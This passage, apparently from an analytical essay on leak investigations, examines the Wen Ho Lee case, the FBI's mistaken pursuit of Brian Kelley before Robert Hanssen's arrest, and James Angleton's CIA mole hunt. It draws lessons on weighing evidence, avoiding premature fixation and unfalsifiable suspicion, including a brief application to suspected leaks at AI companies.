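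Nobody at the FBI seriously questioned the report until December 1998, when a new supervisor in Albuquerque read it and judged it "a piece of junk". The mistaken account of the loss lasted until March 1999, when agents visiting Sandia happened to speak to one of the experts who had written the 1995 summary. By September the government had separated the search for the W-88 leak from the case against Lee. In 2000 the search shifted towards the Defense Department and its contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

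The Senate Judiciary Committee put more of the blame on the FBI than Bellows did. The edited report still contained a sentence saying that other employees might be suspects, and urged the FBI to take over. The committee argued that China's possession of classified data was reason enough for a thorough investigation, whatever had caused its advances. That was reason enough to open a case, but deciding whom to investigate also requires knowing which data leaked and who had them.

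### What Lee had done

The FBI neglected other reasons to suspect Lee. In 1982 a wiretap recorded him calling a former Livermore scientist suspected of passing secrets to China, and Lee later denied making the call. He also admitted sending Taiwanese officials documents that were unclassified but restricted from export. The FBI investigated Lee but closed the case in 1984, after using him to help investigate the other scientist. Ten years later it opened another investigation, because a leading Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos had greeted Lee warmly and indicated that Lee had helped China with computer codes. Lee had never reported knowing the man.

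During 1993 and 1994, Lee moved large numbers of weapons files from the laboratory's classified computer system to an unclassified one, and then to portable tapes. Software at Los Alamos flagged his activity in 1993, but it flagged about 180 people a week, and nobody investigated or told the FBI. The Senate committee suggested that security staff could at least have checked such alerts against the names of people already under investigation. In Lee's case, this check would have connected two fairly independent grounds for suspicion, both concerning computer files.

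Instead, the FBI suspended its inquiry into the codes in November 1995 to wait for the Energy Department's report, and then concentrated on the W-88. In 1997, when Lee was the bureau's only suspect, he copied a current weapons design code onto another tape, using a drive that laboratory staff had installed on his classified computer. The wrong account of the leak fixed suspicion on Lee for a leak nobody had tied to him and drew attention away from a serious breach he was committing at the time.

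Investigators learned late, and partly by accident, that Lee had copied files. Contract examiners polygraphed him on December 23, 1998, and reported that he had passed. The Albuquerque office nearly dropped the case, but FBI examiners later read the same charts as failing or at best inconclusive. Lee had begun deleting files by then. Los Alamos dismissed him on March 8, 1999, two days after the *New York Times* reported on the suspected theft. About two weeks later, investigators found a list of the copied files in his office.

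Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, but not with espionage. He spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information and went free, promising to explain what had happened to the tapes. Judge James Parker told Lee that he had been "terribly wronged" by his detention. Parker apologized for ordering it and said the government had led him astray. In 2006 Lee settled a lawsuit over leaks about him to the press. The government agreed to pay $895,000, and five news organizations agreed to pay $750,000.

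### Did Lee deserve to be investigated?

Bellows was clear that Lee belonged among the suspects, and objected only to his being the sole one. He pointed to Lee's access, his two trips to China and meetings with nuclear scientists there, and the FBI's existing inquiry. Some of the evidence was weaker than it sounds. The laboratory had approved the trips. His wife Sylvia's contacts with Chinese delegations also counted against the couple, but she had at times been helping the FBI. Lee's false statement about the 1982 call and the unreported relationship are harder to explain away.

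Specter stressed how serious the copying was. A senior Los Alamos official testified that the codes could "change the global strategic balance" if they fell into the wrong hands and someone there knew how to use them. A technical expert told the FBI that the files would not be enough to build an American weapon but could save a foreign programme years of research. Investigators never recovered the missing tapes, which Lee says he destroyed.

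Lee admitted that making the tapes was a security violation, but said he had made the copies as backups in case the computers crashed or the laboratory changed its operating system again. He said that he had protected the files with three levels of passwords, and that the laboratory had formally classified them as secret only after dismissing him. The backup explanation does not account for everything he did. On the night after the polygraph test, he tried repeatedly to get back into the secure area, once at 3:31 in the morning. Lee said he wanted to work on a scientific paper. He later deleted, or tried to delete, hundreds of megabytes of evidence.

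This conduct is good evidence that Lee knew he had broken the rules. It is much weaker evidence of espionage, because an employee hiding an embarrassing violation would have similar reasons to delete the files. It is hardly evidence that he gave China information about the W-88 before 1988. The government's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with its claims of extreme danger. It knew about the tapes by June 1999 at the latest, but did not arrest Lee until December and never sought electronic surveillance of him in between.

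### Was there racial bias?

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. Asian American civil rights groups also saw the case as racial profiling. Bellows found no evidence of bias, and the Senate committee agreed.

Bellows had some good evidence. The investigators had collected names based on access, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, and had reviewed every file that met their criteria. Of the twenty Livermore employees on their lists, nine were born in the United States and six in China. An early plan had proposed starting with American citizens "of Chinese heritage", but Bellows found that nobody had carried it out.

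This makes it unlikely that the investigators simply screened for Chinese ancestry. It is weaker evidence that ancestry played no part in singling Lee out from the others on the Los Alamos list, and the figures for that list are blacked out. Ethnicity did enter the FBI's later reasoning. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the grounds for the 1997 surveillance request included China's practice of recruiting ethnic Chinese abroad. Bellows's finding is therefore more persuasive about how the lists were compiled than about the investigation as a whole.

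### Questions to answer before naming anyone

The FBI agent's deleted plan was a good guide to what the investigators should have established. After a first question that is blacked out, he asked when and where the information was available in the United States, when China obtained it, who had access, and who had the opportunity and motive to pass it on. The order is important, because motive comes last. Applied to an organization that suspects a leak, and with the lessons of the case added, the questions become:

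- **What exactly do outsiders have?** The people with the technical knowledge should write the answer, and investigators should read their words and not someone else's summary. Any dissent should stay in.
- **How did the organization find out?** A source may be mistaken or may want to start a hunt for spies. In this case Chinese intelligence had apparently sent the source, and the document still contained real secrets.
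- **When did the information exist, and when did outsiders first have it?** These dates limit who could be responsible, but only if they refer to the information that leaked and not to the whole project.
- **Where was it, and how many people could have known it?** The count should include contractors, partners and former staff. Investigators should also list the places they have not checked, and nobody should edit that list out.
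- **Could outsiders have reached the same result independently?** They may have worked from published research, or simply faced the same problem and found the same solution.

The last question is especially important for an AI company, because competing researchers read the same papers and often try similar ideas. Similarity alone is weak evidence of a leak, but specific details can be much stronger. A rival that uses the same general training method may well have invented it, but independent discovery becomes very hard to believe if the rival's documents also contain an internal project name or the same uncorrected error in a table. The Chinese document was persuasive because it contained specific facts about American warheads. China's progress in building smaller warheads was much weaker evidence, because its scientists had been trying to do that anyway.

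## Fixing on one suspect: Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

In the Lee case, officials were wrong about what had leaked. The FBI had much stronger grounds for its hunt for the mole who turned out to be its own agent Robert Hanssen, because sources had died, operations had failed, and someone had clearly betrayed them. It still spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, and eventually asked prosecutors whether they could charge him. Its error was premature fixation, which means settling on one suspect before properly examining the alternatives, then using new evidence to build the case against that person instead of to test it.

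The main public account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). It is a 31-page summary of a secret report based on more than 200 interviews, including extensive interviews with Hanssen. The summary refers to Kelley only as a CIA suspect, but he later identified himself and described the investigation in a CIA journal.

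### The losses of 1985 and 1986

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly all their important human sources against the Soviet Union. Aldrich Ames of the CIA had begun giving names to the KGB in the spring of 1985, and Hanssen volunteered to spy for the KGB that October. Hanssen had joined the FBI in 1976 and sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence between 1979 and 1981, stopping after his wife caught him reading a message from them. Within two months of approaching the KGB, he had named two KGB officers who were spying for the FBI, Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin. Ames had already betrayed both men, and the Soviets executed them. By the end of 1991 the KGB had paid Hanssen at least $500,000 and three diamonds.

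The FBI learned in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested the two officers, and it set up the task force that found that as many as 250 people in one office had probably known about them. In September 1987 the task force reported that it had no evidence of a current mole in the FBI. It did not mention that it had investigated almost nobody there, an omission the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General pointed out in its 1997 review of the Ames case. A senior official reading the 1987 report could easily have thought that the FBI had cleared its own staff.

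Two later studies did little better. One team reviewed old allegations in chronological order and by late 1988 had covered only the 1950s and 1960s. It had concluded that there were two moles in the FBI before 1964, but the Bureau abandoned the project before it reached the recent losses. The other team examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant ones, but the team suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely cause.

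### Forty names and no ranking

In 1991 the two agencies formed a joint team to explain the losses. By August 1992 it had strong evidence against Ames. He had known about nearly all the compromised operations. He had bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage on a salary of at most $50,000, and his credit card bills reached $30,000 a month. A CIA officer on the team had matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

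The team's final report, in March 1993, concluded that the CIA had a mole but listed Ames as just one of 40 employees with access. It raised the possibility of a mole in the FBI too, but included no comparable list of FBI employees.

Listing suspects without ranking them is the opposite error from fixation, because it ignores evidence that investigators already have. Suppose that Ames's pattern of meetings and deposits was 1,000 times as likely for a spy as for an innocent officer (an invented figure, but not an extreme one). As one of forty suspects, he would have started at odds of 39 to 1 against being the mole, and this evidence would have changed the odds to about 26 to 1 in favor. The unranked list was also unfair to the other 39, because it made them look as suspicious as Ames.

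The harm was mainly delay. In August 1992, nobody on the joint team suggested that the FBI open an investigation of Ames, and both agencies waited seven months for the report. By then the FBI squad that was supposed to pursue the team's suspects had largely disbanded. The Bureau put together a new squad, which soon concentrated on Ames and arrested him in February 1994.

Leaving FBI employees out of the search for suspects did more lasting harm. A manager can go back to the evidence later and rank a list of forty names, but the ranking will not include anyone left off the list. The team should have ranked its suspects, given its reasons, and stated which groups it had not examined.

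### How Kelley became the suspect

Ames's spying could not explain every leak. The writer Pete Earley, a friend of Kelley's, notes that someone had exposed Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general spying for the United States, before Ames began working for the KGB. Someone had also warned the Soviets in 1989 that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official. The case against Bloch collapsed, and prosecutors never charged him with spying.

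The Bloch case drew attention to Kelley because he had made it possible. According to The Washington Times (2011), he had worked out how Moscow communicated with its deep-cover agents, which led the CIA to Bloch. Kelley told *60 Minutes* that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the investigation and that the mole hunters "eliminated everybody but me" (CBS News, *To Catch A Spy*).

But people at the FBI also knew about Bloch, and one of them, Hanssen, had told the KGB. Suppose that only seven people at the FBI had known, and that each of the 14 people at the two agencies was equally likely to be the source. An investigator who left out the FBI and cleared the other six people at the CIA would have been certain that Kelley was guilty. With the FBI included, the chance that Kelley was guilty would have been one in eight. Even if each CIA officer had seemed three times as likely to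 be the mole as each FBI agent, it would have been only 30%.

The inspectors nevertheless called the initial choice of Kelley "understandable", given what the FBI knew. Ames and Harold Nicholson, both spies the FBI caught in the 1990s, had worked for the CIA. Kelley seemed to have known more than anyone else about several of the lost cases, and a Russian intelligence officer had visited a park near his home. These facts made it reasonable to investigate him first, but they did not come close to proving that he was a spy.

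David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads and lost cases had pointed to the CIA, and that whenever his team looked at the FBI, the information led back to the CIA. He called it an insult to claim that the Bureau had refused to look at itself. Belief in another CIA mole also outlasted the Kelley case. The Intercept (2022) describes a separate hunt, begun in the 1990s, for a suspected CIA officer whom investigators called the "fourth man". No one has been arrested or charged in it.

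Some evidence supports Szady's view that the FBI considered its own staff. In the podcast episode *The Hunt for a Russian Mole in the FBI* (Williams, 2026), retired agent Wayne Barnes recalls an undercover operation in 1998. His superiors told him that the mole "could be someone in the FBI" and sent him to a film market in California to befriend a former Soviet intelligence officer. He was to show the man photographs of a dozen senior American intelligence officials and ask him to point out the mole. If Barnes remembers the briefing correctly, at least some managers had not ruled out a mole in the FBI.

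The FBI did not open an inquiry into its own staff until late 2000, although it had good reason to do so earlier. In July 1993, Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in the garage of the man's apartment building and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia". The officer refused his package, and Moscow complained to the US government, apparently thinking the approach was an official provocation. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen. Then, in 1996, it arrested Earl Pitts, another of its agents, for spying for Moscow.

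The FBI may have been reluctant partly because an earlier search of its own ranks had done great harm. A Soviet source's claim that the KGB had a mole in the Bureau set off a hunt that clouded the careers of hundreds of agents over three decades, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy*. It was reasonable to want to avoid another such hunt, but investigators could have checked who had read certain files, or who had unexplained money, without telling anyone's colleagues or delaying a promotion.

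### How the FBI read the evidence

The FBI watched Kelley around the clock, tapped his telephones and computers, and secretly searched his home and office. Kelley wrote in *The Movie Breach* (2008) that the FBI found nothing pointing to his guilt. The frustrated investigators nicknamed him the "Evil Genius", apparently because they took the lack of evidence as a sign of his skill as a spy.

The team got Kelley to take a polygraph test by pretending to need his help with a defector who did not exist. He passed, and the examiner was adamant about the result. Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, says the team took this as a sign that he was "the ice man", able to beat the machine. Given the polygraph's record, a pass is only weak evidence of innocence, but it would be evidence of guilt only if spies passed more often than innocent people, which nobody has shown.

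The FBI then sent a man posing as a Russian intelligence officer to Kelley's door to offer him a passport and a way out of the country. The next morning, Kelley reported the visit to a senior FBI official, not knowing that the official led the mole hunt. Moustakas says the investigators decided Kelley had recognized the trap. A real spy might have done so. But if half of all spies and almost every innocent officer would have reported the visitor, the report should have roughly halved the odds that Kelley was guilty. The team instead treated it as a reason to suspect him more.

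The long surveillance of Kelley deserved more weight, although it was not conclusive. Hanssen broke with the KGB in 1991 and, apart from the failed approach in the garage, did not resume spying until 1999. Agents watching him through most of those years would not have seen him meet a Russian or leave a package either. The FBI could not have known that its mole had stopped, so it could reasonably discount some of the lack of evidence from surveillance. Searches of Kelley's home and finances were a better test, since a spy who has stopped may still have unexplained money or old equipment.

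When agents searched Kelley's home, they found a hand-drawn map of his jogging routes in the park where the Russian had been. They thought its marks showed where Kelley left documents. Such a map was unremarkable for someone who ran in the park and lived about a tenth of a mile away, and Hanssen lived even closer. Years of searching will turn up something odd about almost anyone, and the FBI could not judge how odd the map was because it had not searched the homes of other possible suspects.

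Some of the FBI's information about the mole was accurate. In February 1999 agents asked Kathleen Hunt, a CIA colleague of Kelley's, whether he talked about diamonds, looked at internet pornography or went to strip clubs. All three fitted Hanssen. The questions could have cleared Kelley if the investigators had been willing to count a poor match as evidence that they had the wrong man.

Kelley and Moustakas are the main sources for the team's reactions, and both had good reason to present the team unfavourably. The inspectors independently reached a similar conclusion, though they wrote that Kelley's behaviour was ambiguous and sometimes suspicious. They thought the FBI became convinced of his guilt partly because of this behaviour and partly because it believed he had emerged from an "objective and scientific process". The squad had become so committed to the belief that he was guilty that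 it "lost a measure of objectivity".

Investigators' confidence in their method made each failure easier to explain away. Because they believed a careful analysis had already identified the spy, they could take a search that found nothing as a sign of his skill. But the analysis depended on an assumption about where the spy worked, and searching Kelley's home could not test that assumption; investigators could test it only by looking for suspects at the FBI.

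### Doubts that never reached the prosecutors

CBS News found that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley was telling the truth. Several senior FBI managers also had serious doubts, but they pressed the squad to finish its work without questioning the premises. The inspectors criticized the managers for deferring too much to the agents on the case.

Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent working on the Pitts case from outside the squad, thought that Moscow had shown surprisingly little interest in what Pitts could offer, and inferred that it had a better-placed source in the FBI. He says that when he raised this in February 1999, he was told that the Bureau was 99.9% sure it had no spy, and that officials then denied him the files he needed. Pitts had told his debriefers that they might want to look at Hanssen. A convicted spy's hunch is weak evidence, but Pitts had named a specific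 person whose records the FBI could have checked quietly.

The CIA's representatives could also have challenged the squad, but they were not equal partners in the investigation. The FBI did not even keep them informed about Pitts. The people most likely to notice that an FBI agent fitted the facts therefore lacked some of the information they needed.

The squad eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report describing Kelley as a KGB mole and asking whether prosecutors could charge him with espionage. Some managers had doubts and expected the department to decline for lack of evidence, but they let the report go forward in language that showed no doubt. They were in effect relying on the prosecutors to stop a weak case, but the FBI left out important weaknesses in the case and setbacks in the investigation, so the prosecutors could not judge it properly.

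The problem extended beyond one report. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), the FBI had tended not to volunteer unfavourable facts to the lawyers who prepared its applications for secret surveillance. Those lawyers had too many applications to spend much time on any one and dealt with a headquarters supervisor instead of the agent running the case. Many of the applications the inspectors examined omitted critical facts.

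### What happened to Kelley

On August 18, 1999, FBI agents questioned Kelley at CIA headquarters for four hours. Until then he had not known he was a suspect. They told him they knew what he had done and even what the KGB called him, and one of them slammed down the jogging map, now stamped "secret", and demanded an explanation. Moustakas says they threatened him with capital charges. Kelley told The Washington Times he answered: "Your facts are wrong. Your conclusions are wrong. Your underlying hypothesis is wrong."

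The CIA suspended Kelley with pay, and he spent the next year and a half at home expecting to be arrested. The agents also went to his relatives and colleagues and, according to Moustakas, told his sisters, daughters and friends that he was a Russian agent. Earley writes that one agent told Kelley's son that his father was "worse than Aldrich Ames", and that many of Kelley's friends at the CIA shunned him. Kelley later said he could understand agents being hostile to him, but that the threats and lies directed at his family were inexcusable.

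The delay also helped the real mole, Hanssen. By July 1999 he had read about the hunt for Kelley in the FBI's files. He contacted the Russians again that month and received $50,000 in August. Over the following year or so, while the FBI still suspected Kelley, he sent them the names of several people under investigation for espionage, along with information about two FBI sources in Russian intelligence and two important technical operations.

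### The tape

To strengthen its case against Kelley, the FBI spread word in Moscow that it would pay well for information. In 2000 it obtained part of the KGB's file on the mole, reportedly for $7 million. According to Kelley, citing the writer David Wise, the package included copies of letters the mole wrote between 1985 and 1988, a recording of two short telephone calls from 1986, and two partial fingerprints from a plastic bag in which he had wrapped a delivery.

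The team gathered to listen to the recording, expecting to hear Kelley. Someone who was there told CBS News that the voice was clearly not Kelley's, but that some investigators said he must have had someone else make the call. Then someone from the FBI recognized the voice as Hanssen's.

This was better evidence than anything the FBI had gathered by watching Kelley, because it came from the mole's own dealings with the KGB and could identify someone not yet under suspicion. If the FBI had obtained only the letters, and they had contained no clue to their author, the squad might well have kept believing that Kelley wrote them.

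The FBI then investigated Hanssen far more effectively than it had Kelley. Kelley thought the file alone would have supported only relatively minor charges, so agents wanted to catch Hanssen in the act. They lured him back from a State Department posting with a promotion to a specially created computer security job, and assigned a young surveillance specialist to work beside him. On February 12, 2001, they found $50,000 the Russians had left for him at a drop site. They arrested him on February 18, just after he had left a package of classified documents under a footbridge in a Virginia park. He pleaded guilty that July, received a life sentence the following year, and died in prison in 2023.

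Kelley learned of the arrest from his son, who had heard it on the news. The FBI apologized five months later, under pressure from Congress. Kelley returned to the CIA, lectured there on the Hanssen case, and received a medal for his career when he retired. He died in 2011. The day after, Earley had lunch with one of the agents who had investigated Kelley, who told him how much he regretted the false accusation.

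Szady told CBS that he would not have done anything differently, and that catching Hanssen proved the investigation had never stopped with Kelley. He deserves some credit, because buying the file was a good decision and his team accepted what it showed. But the FBI bought the file to convict Kelley, and would probably have kept investigating him if the seller had not had a recording.

### What would have exposed the error sooner

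The simplest check was the audit of database searches that the inspectors thought would have singled Hanssen out. Innocent staff would have faced an interview only if their searches were hard to explain. But the database dated only from 1995, so an audit could not have caught him during his most damaging years.

An earlier opportunity came in August 1990. Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered the conversation differently, but the inspectors believed Wauck had said enough to justify a follow-up.

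Cash in a drawer is weak evidence by itself, and the supervisor may not have known that Hanssen had access to many of the operations the FBI was losing. Someone who knew both facts would have had a much stronger reason to investigate him. But the FBI had no central office that collected such reports, and no procedure required the supervisor to pass this one on.

Szady objected that the FBI could not analyse every employee's finances merely because there might be a mole. That is a fair objection to checking everyone, but the FBI could have started with employees who had known about several of the lost operations. Its records of who had seen which files were so poor, however, that it often couldn't identify those employees. CIA staff were easier to investigate because the joint team could count 40 with access, while the FBI's task force had given up on its own list. Investigators should have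 treated the FBI's missing records as a reason to be less sure that the mole was at the CIA.

The inspectors recommended a permanent unit that would only investigate whether someone had penetrated the FBI, and a senior post in the counterespionage section for an official from another agency. The unit or the official might have challenged the case against Kelley, having no stake in the squad being right. The FBI set up such a unit in 2002 but also had it run two other programmes, and disagreed that it should work only on moles in the Bureau.

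Three years later another spy inside the FBI, the analyst Leandro Aragoncillo, downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines in three and a half months and passed them to current and former Philippine officials. He pleaded guilty in 2006 and received a ten-year sentence.

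## Suspicion that no evidence can refute: the CIA mole hunt of the 1960s

FBI agents took Brian Kelley's clean test results as a sign of his skill. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, had reasoned in a similar way in the 1960s. He came to believe that the KGB had moles inside the CIA and was sending false defectors to protect them. He believed sources who supported this theory and treated those who contradicted it as part of the plot, so he could make almost any fact fit.

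A suspicion like this is unfalsifiable, meaning that every possible finding, including a clean one, counts as a sign of guilt. Likelihood ratios show why this is a mistake. Suppose that a search would turn up suspicious equipment in the homes of 40% of spies and 1% of innocent people. Finding the equipment is then 40 times as likely if the suspect is a spy, a likelihood ratio of 40. A search would find nothing in the homes of 60% of spies and 99% of innocent people, a ratio of about 0.6, so finding nothing should cut the odds of guilt by about two-fifths. If finding the equipment is evidence of guilt, finding nothing must be evidence of innocence, because spies can only be more likely than innocent people to have the equipment if they are less likely to be without it.

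An investigator may answer that a good spy would hide everything. This is reasonable, and it weakens a clean search as evidence of innocence. If the search would find equipment in only 1% of spies' homes, the ratio for finding nothing rises to 1, and the search should not change the odds that the suspect is a spy. A clean search could count against the suspect only if searches found suspicious objects less often in spies' homes than in other people's. Finding such an object would then be evidence of innocence, which investigators who use this argument seldom accept.

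### Why Angleton expected deception

The main declassified account, *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), is by a senior CIA officer who drew on the agency's internal studies and interviews. Angleton ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, and his fear of Soviet deception had a real basis. As a young officer in wartime London, he had learned that the British had caught virtually all the German agents in Britain and were using many of them to send false reports to Germany. He also knew that in the 1920s the Soviet secret police had controlled the Trust, a supposed anti-Bolshevik movement that several Western services supported. Poland's communist government ran a similar deception against the CIA and the British between 1948 and 1952.

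Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and a friend of Angleton's, visited the CIA 113 times between 1949 and 1951. He met with Angleton on 22 of those visits, and long lunches often followed. Philby defected to Moscow in 1963. The Soviets had arrested Petr Popov, a CIA source in their military intelligence service, in 1959, and Angleton concluded that someone inside the CIA had betrayed Popov.

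### The man whose name began with K

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. His one lead about the CIA concerned an agent code-named Sasha who had worked in Germany by 1953. Golitsyn thought that Sasha's real name sounded Polish, began with K and ended in "ski". He picked out Klibanski from a list of CIA employees with Slavic names. It was the birth name of Peter Karlow, an officer who had served in Germany.

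This was a fair reason to look at Karlow. The FBI investigated him and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. In February 1964 Golitsyn supplied more details, which led the CIA to Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had worked in Munich under the name Aleksandr Kopatskiy. Kopatskiy fitted the original clue as well as Klibanski did, and Sasha is a common short form of Aleksandr.

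Orlov had stopped working for the CIA in 1961, so the one lead Golitsyn had brought from the KGB was now of little use. Royden treats the identification as firm, but the journalist David Wise, whose book on the hunt Deseret News summarized, objected that the FBI never proved Orlov was a spy. According to CF2R's *In his defector he trusted*, Angleton could not believe that such a simple man was Sasha, and he went on looking inside the CIA's Soviet division.

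By then Golitsyn's story had changed. In his early debriefings he had said he knew of no mole in the CIA except Sasha, and had ruled out a KGB agent as high as a country desk. In October 1964 he named five CIA employees as moles and told the agency's director that there could be 30. He had learned nothing new from the KGB in the meantime, but he had gained Angleton's support and access to CIA files. Royden found that, except in Orlov's case, the accusations came from Golitsyn's general knowledge of KGB methods and from reading those files.

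Someone who searches personnel files for people who match his idea of a mole will find some whether or not there is a mole, so an accusation made this way has almost no value as evidence. The main suspects had all served in Berlin in the late 1950s, as had many of their colleagues. Royden concludes that no defector should ever see an organization's information beyond what that defector reported.

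Golitsyn also picked up ideas from the people questioning him. In August 1962 he reportedly said that the split between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his debriefers wondered aloud whether the split might be a deception, and Golitsyn was soon insisting that it was. Angleton adopted the claim and still held it after events had discredited it.

### How the theory explained away other defectors

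Another KGB officer, Yuriy Nosenko, contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in January 1964. His information identified a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, and he described in detail the listening system in the American embassy in Moscow. Golitsyn at once suggested that Nosenko was a plant sent to draw attention away from his own leads, and Angleton agreed.

The mole hunters' argument was circular. They reasoned that the KGB must have sent Nosenko to protect its moles, and that it could not run such a deception without moles to report whether the CIA believed it. They therefore took anyone from Soviet intelligence who vouched for Nosenko to be another plant. They concluded that Golitsyn was the only KGB defector telling the truth because he was the only one who supported their theory.

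Under these rules, further witnesses could not help Nosenko, because an honest source would vouch for him if he was genuine and a dishonest one would do so if he was a plant. Each endorsement had a likelihood ratio of 1, as did ten of them together. But to discount them all, Angleton had to assume that the KGB was running more and more false agents, and each extra one made his theory less plausible. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal the Complex Legacy of James Angleton* describes a memo by a former believer at the CIA, who recalled that outsiders could accept that Nosenko and perhaps a few others were false, but not that nearly everyone was. The believers tended to reply that their critics had not seen all the information.

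A better test of a defector would have been whether he provided anything the KGB would never let a plant give away. For example, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, passed missile manuals to the CIA and the British. His first delivery also included valid lists of Soviet agents abroad, which the KGB was unlikely to sacrifice for a deception. Angleton at first accepted Penkovsky's material as genuine, but Golitsyn later persuaded him that Penkovsky too had been under KGB control, even though the Soviets executed Penkovsky in May 1963.

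Nosenko's case was harder to judge at the time. Golitsyn had already given vaguer leads to both the Admiralty spy and the embassy microphones, so a sceptic could argue that the KGB was giving up secrets that were already partly exposed. Nosenko had also lied about his rank and some smaller matters. But the investigators held Golitsyn to a looser standard, though he claimed that as a junior officer of 26 he had personally presented Stalin with plans for reforming the KGB, which Royden thinks highly unlikely.

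The CIA did not test Nosenko fairly either. Someone told the polygraph examiner beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the purpose was to break his story. The examiner accused him of deception in every answer, although later reviewers found no sign of it in several key answers. The CIA then confined him for more than three years, mostly in near-total isolation. Angleton's part in the confinement is disputed, and Royden reports that the CIA's director and his operations chief approved it. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security and the FBI both concluded that Nosenko was genuine. The Office of Security credited him with information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 agents or contacts, which was a great deal for the KGB to give up for a deception. In January 1969 Angleton still disagreed, because accepting Nosenko would have meant rejecting Golitsyn.

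### The hunt inside the CIA

In November 1964 the CIA and the FBI began a joint inquiry into Golitsyn's accusations, code-named HONETOL after FBI director Hoover and Golitsyn's first name, Anatoliy. The FBI withdrew within months, but the CIA continued. Richard Kovich, one of the five people Golitsyn had named, was a case officer in the Soviet division. Angleton had once sent him orchids to congratulate him on his work with a Soviet source. The CIA bugged Kovich's home and office and found nothing suspicious, according to The New York Sun's *Richard Kovich, 79, CIA Mole Suspect Who Cleared Name*. Angleton still blocked his promotion. Kovich learned how far the accusations had gone only when he asked for his personnel files after leaving the staff in 1974.

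Even officers who believed the theory could come under suspicion. David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, was convinced that Nosenko was a plant, and in 1966 his division judged at least twelve other Soviet sources to be plants as well. Golitsyn still suspected Murphy, apparently in part because Murphy had refused him some files. The FBI saw no reason to investigate, and Angleton's own staff cleared Murphy in 1970 after a thorough review, but Angleton continued to distrust him.

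Eventually Angleton himself came under suspicion. Clare Petty, who worked on his staff, had failed to find a mole and wondered whether the mole was his boss. Angleton had been close to Philby, had trusted Golitsyn and had obstructed operations against the Soviet Union, all of which a KGB agent might have done. The Intercept reports that Petty recorded 30 hours of commentary on the idea. There is no evidence that Angleton was a Soviet agent, but Petty was using Angleton's method correctly. The method could not identify spies, because it could implicate the chief mole hunter as easily as anyone else.

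Published counts of the people harmed range from a handful to more than 120, partly because they measure different things. Royden writes that reviewers examined the files of "scores" of officers. Crime Library's *James Jesus Angleton*, a popular account, reports that Golitsyn singled out 40 officers and that the CIA closely investigated 14 of them. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym* entry on HONETOL also gives 14, and notes that the inquiry found no espionage. Wise counted more than 50 cases in his book, and Deseret News took from it a figure of more than 120 careers damaged or destroyed.

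The lowest count comes from Cleveland Cram, a retired officer who wrote a classified history of Angleton's staff. In *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1993), a review of books on the subject, he wrote that the hunt focused on only a handful of officers in the operations directorate, and that the FBI rejected all four major cases it saw. Cram had unusually good access to the records and, as a harsh critic of Angleton, little reason to play down the damage. The figure of 14 seems reasonable for officers under close investigation, but 120 is believable only if it includes people whose careers suffered less directly.

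### Lost sources and a missed spy

If the KGB controlled every Soviet source, there was no point in recruiting any. Royden reports that Angleton's position harmed operations against the Soviet Union for almost two decades, and that veterans remembered those operations as paralysed. Wise made a similar claim, adding that the lingering fear of KGB plants led the CIA to turn away Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet defence researcher, three times before he became one of its best sources.

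"Paralysed" is probably too strong a word for the mole hunt's effect on the CIA's Soviet operations. The CIA ran Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, in Rangoon from 1965 to 1968 and in New Delhi in the 1970s, although Angleton insisted throughout that Polyakov was a double agent. Tolkachev first approached the CIA in 1977, more than two years after Angleton had left, so the agency's caution towards him cannot have been due to Angleton alone. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, the CIA's chief historian, Robarge (2009), does not accept that Angleton effectively shut down Soviet operations or that the mole hunt "shattered" the agency.

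The mole hunt failed most clearly at finding spies. The KGB had a valuable source in the American military in Germany, an officer who passed on CIA material whenever he could. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence monograph, Golitsyn had probably seen reports from both this officer and Orlov, and had confused the two. Nosenko also had a lead to the officer. Combining it with Golitsyn's would very likely have identified him, but Angleton's staff did not follow up Nosenko's lead because they thought Nosenko was a plant. Golitsyn's lead had also started a search for the Admiralty spy, and the British, who did not suspect Nosenko, used his information to finish it.

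### Compensation

Compensating employees required legislation from the US Congress. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) allowed the CIA's director to give money, reinstatement or promotion to present or former employees whose careers had suffered unfairly from allegations of disloyalty. The power lasted one fiscal year, and no court could review how the director used it. The *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) revived it for former employees, again for one year.

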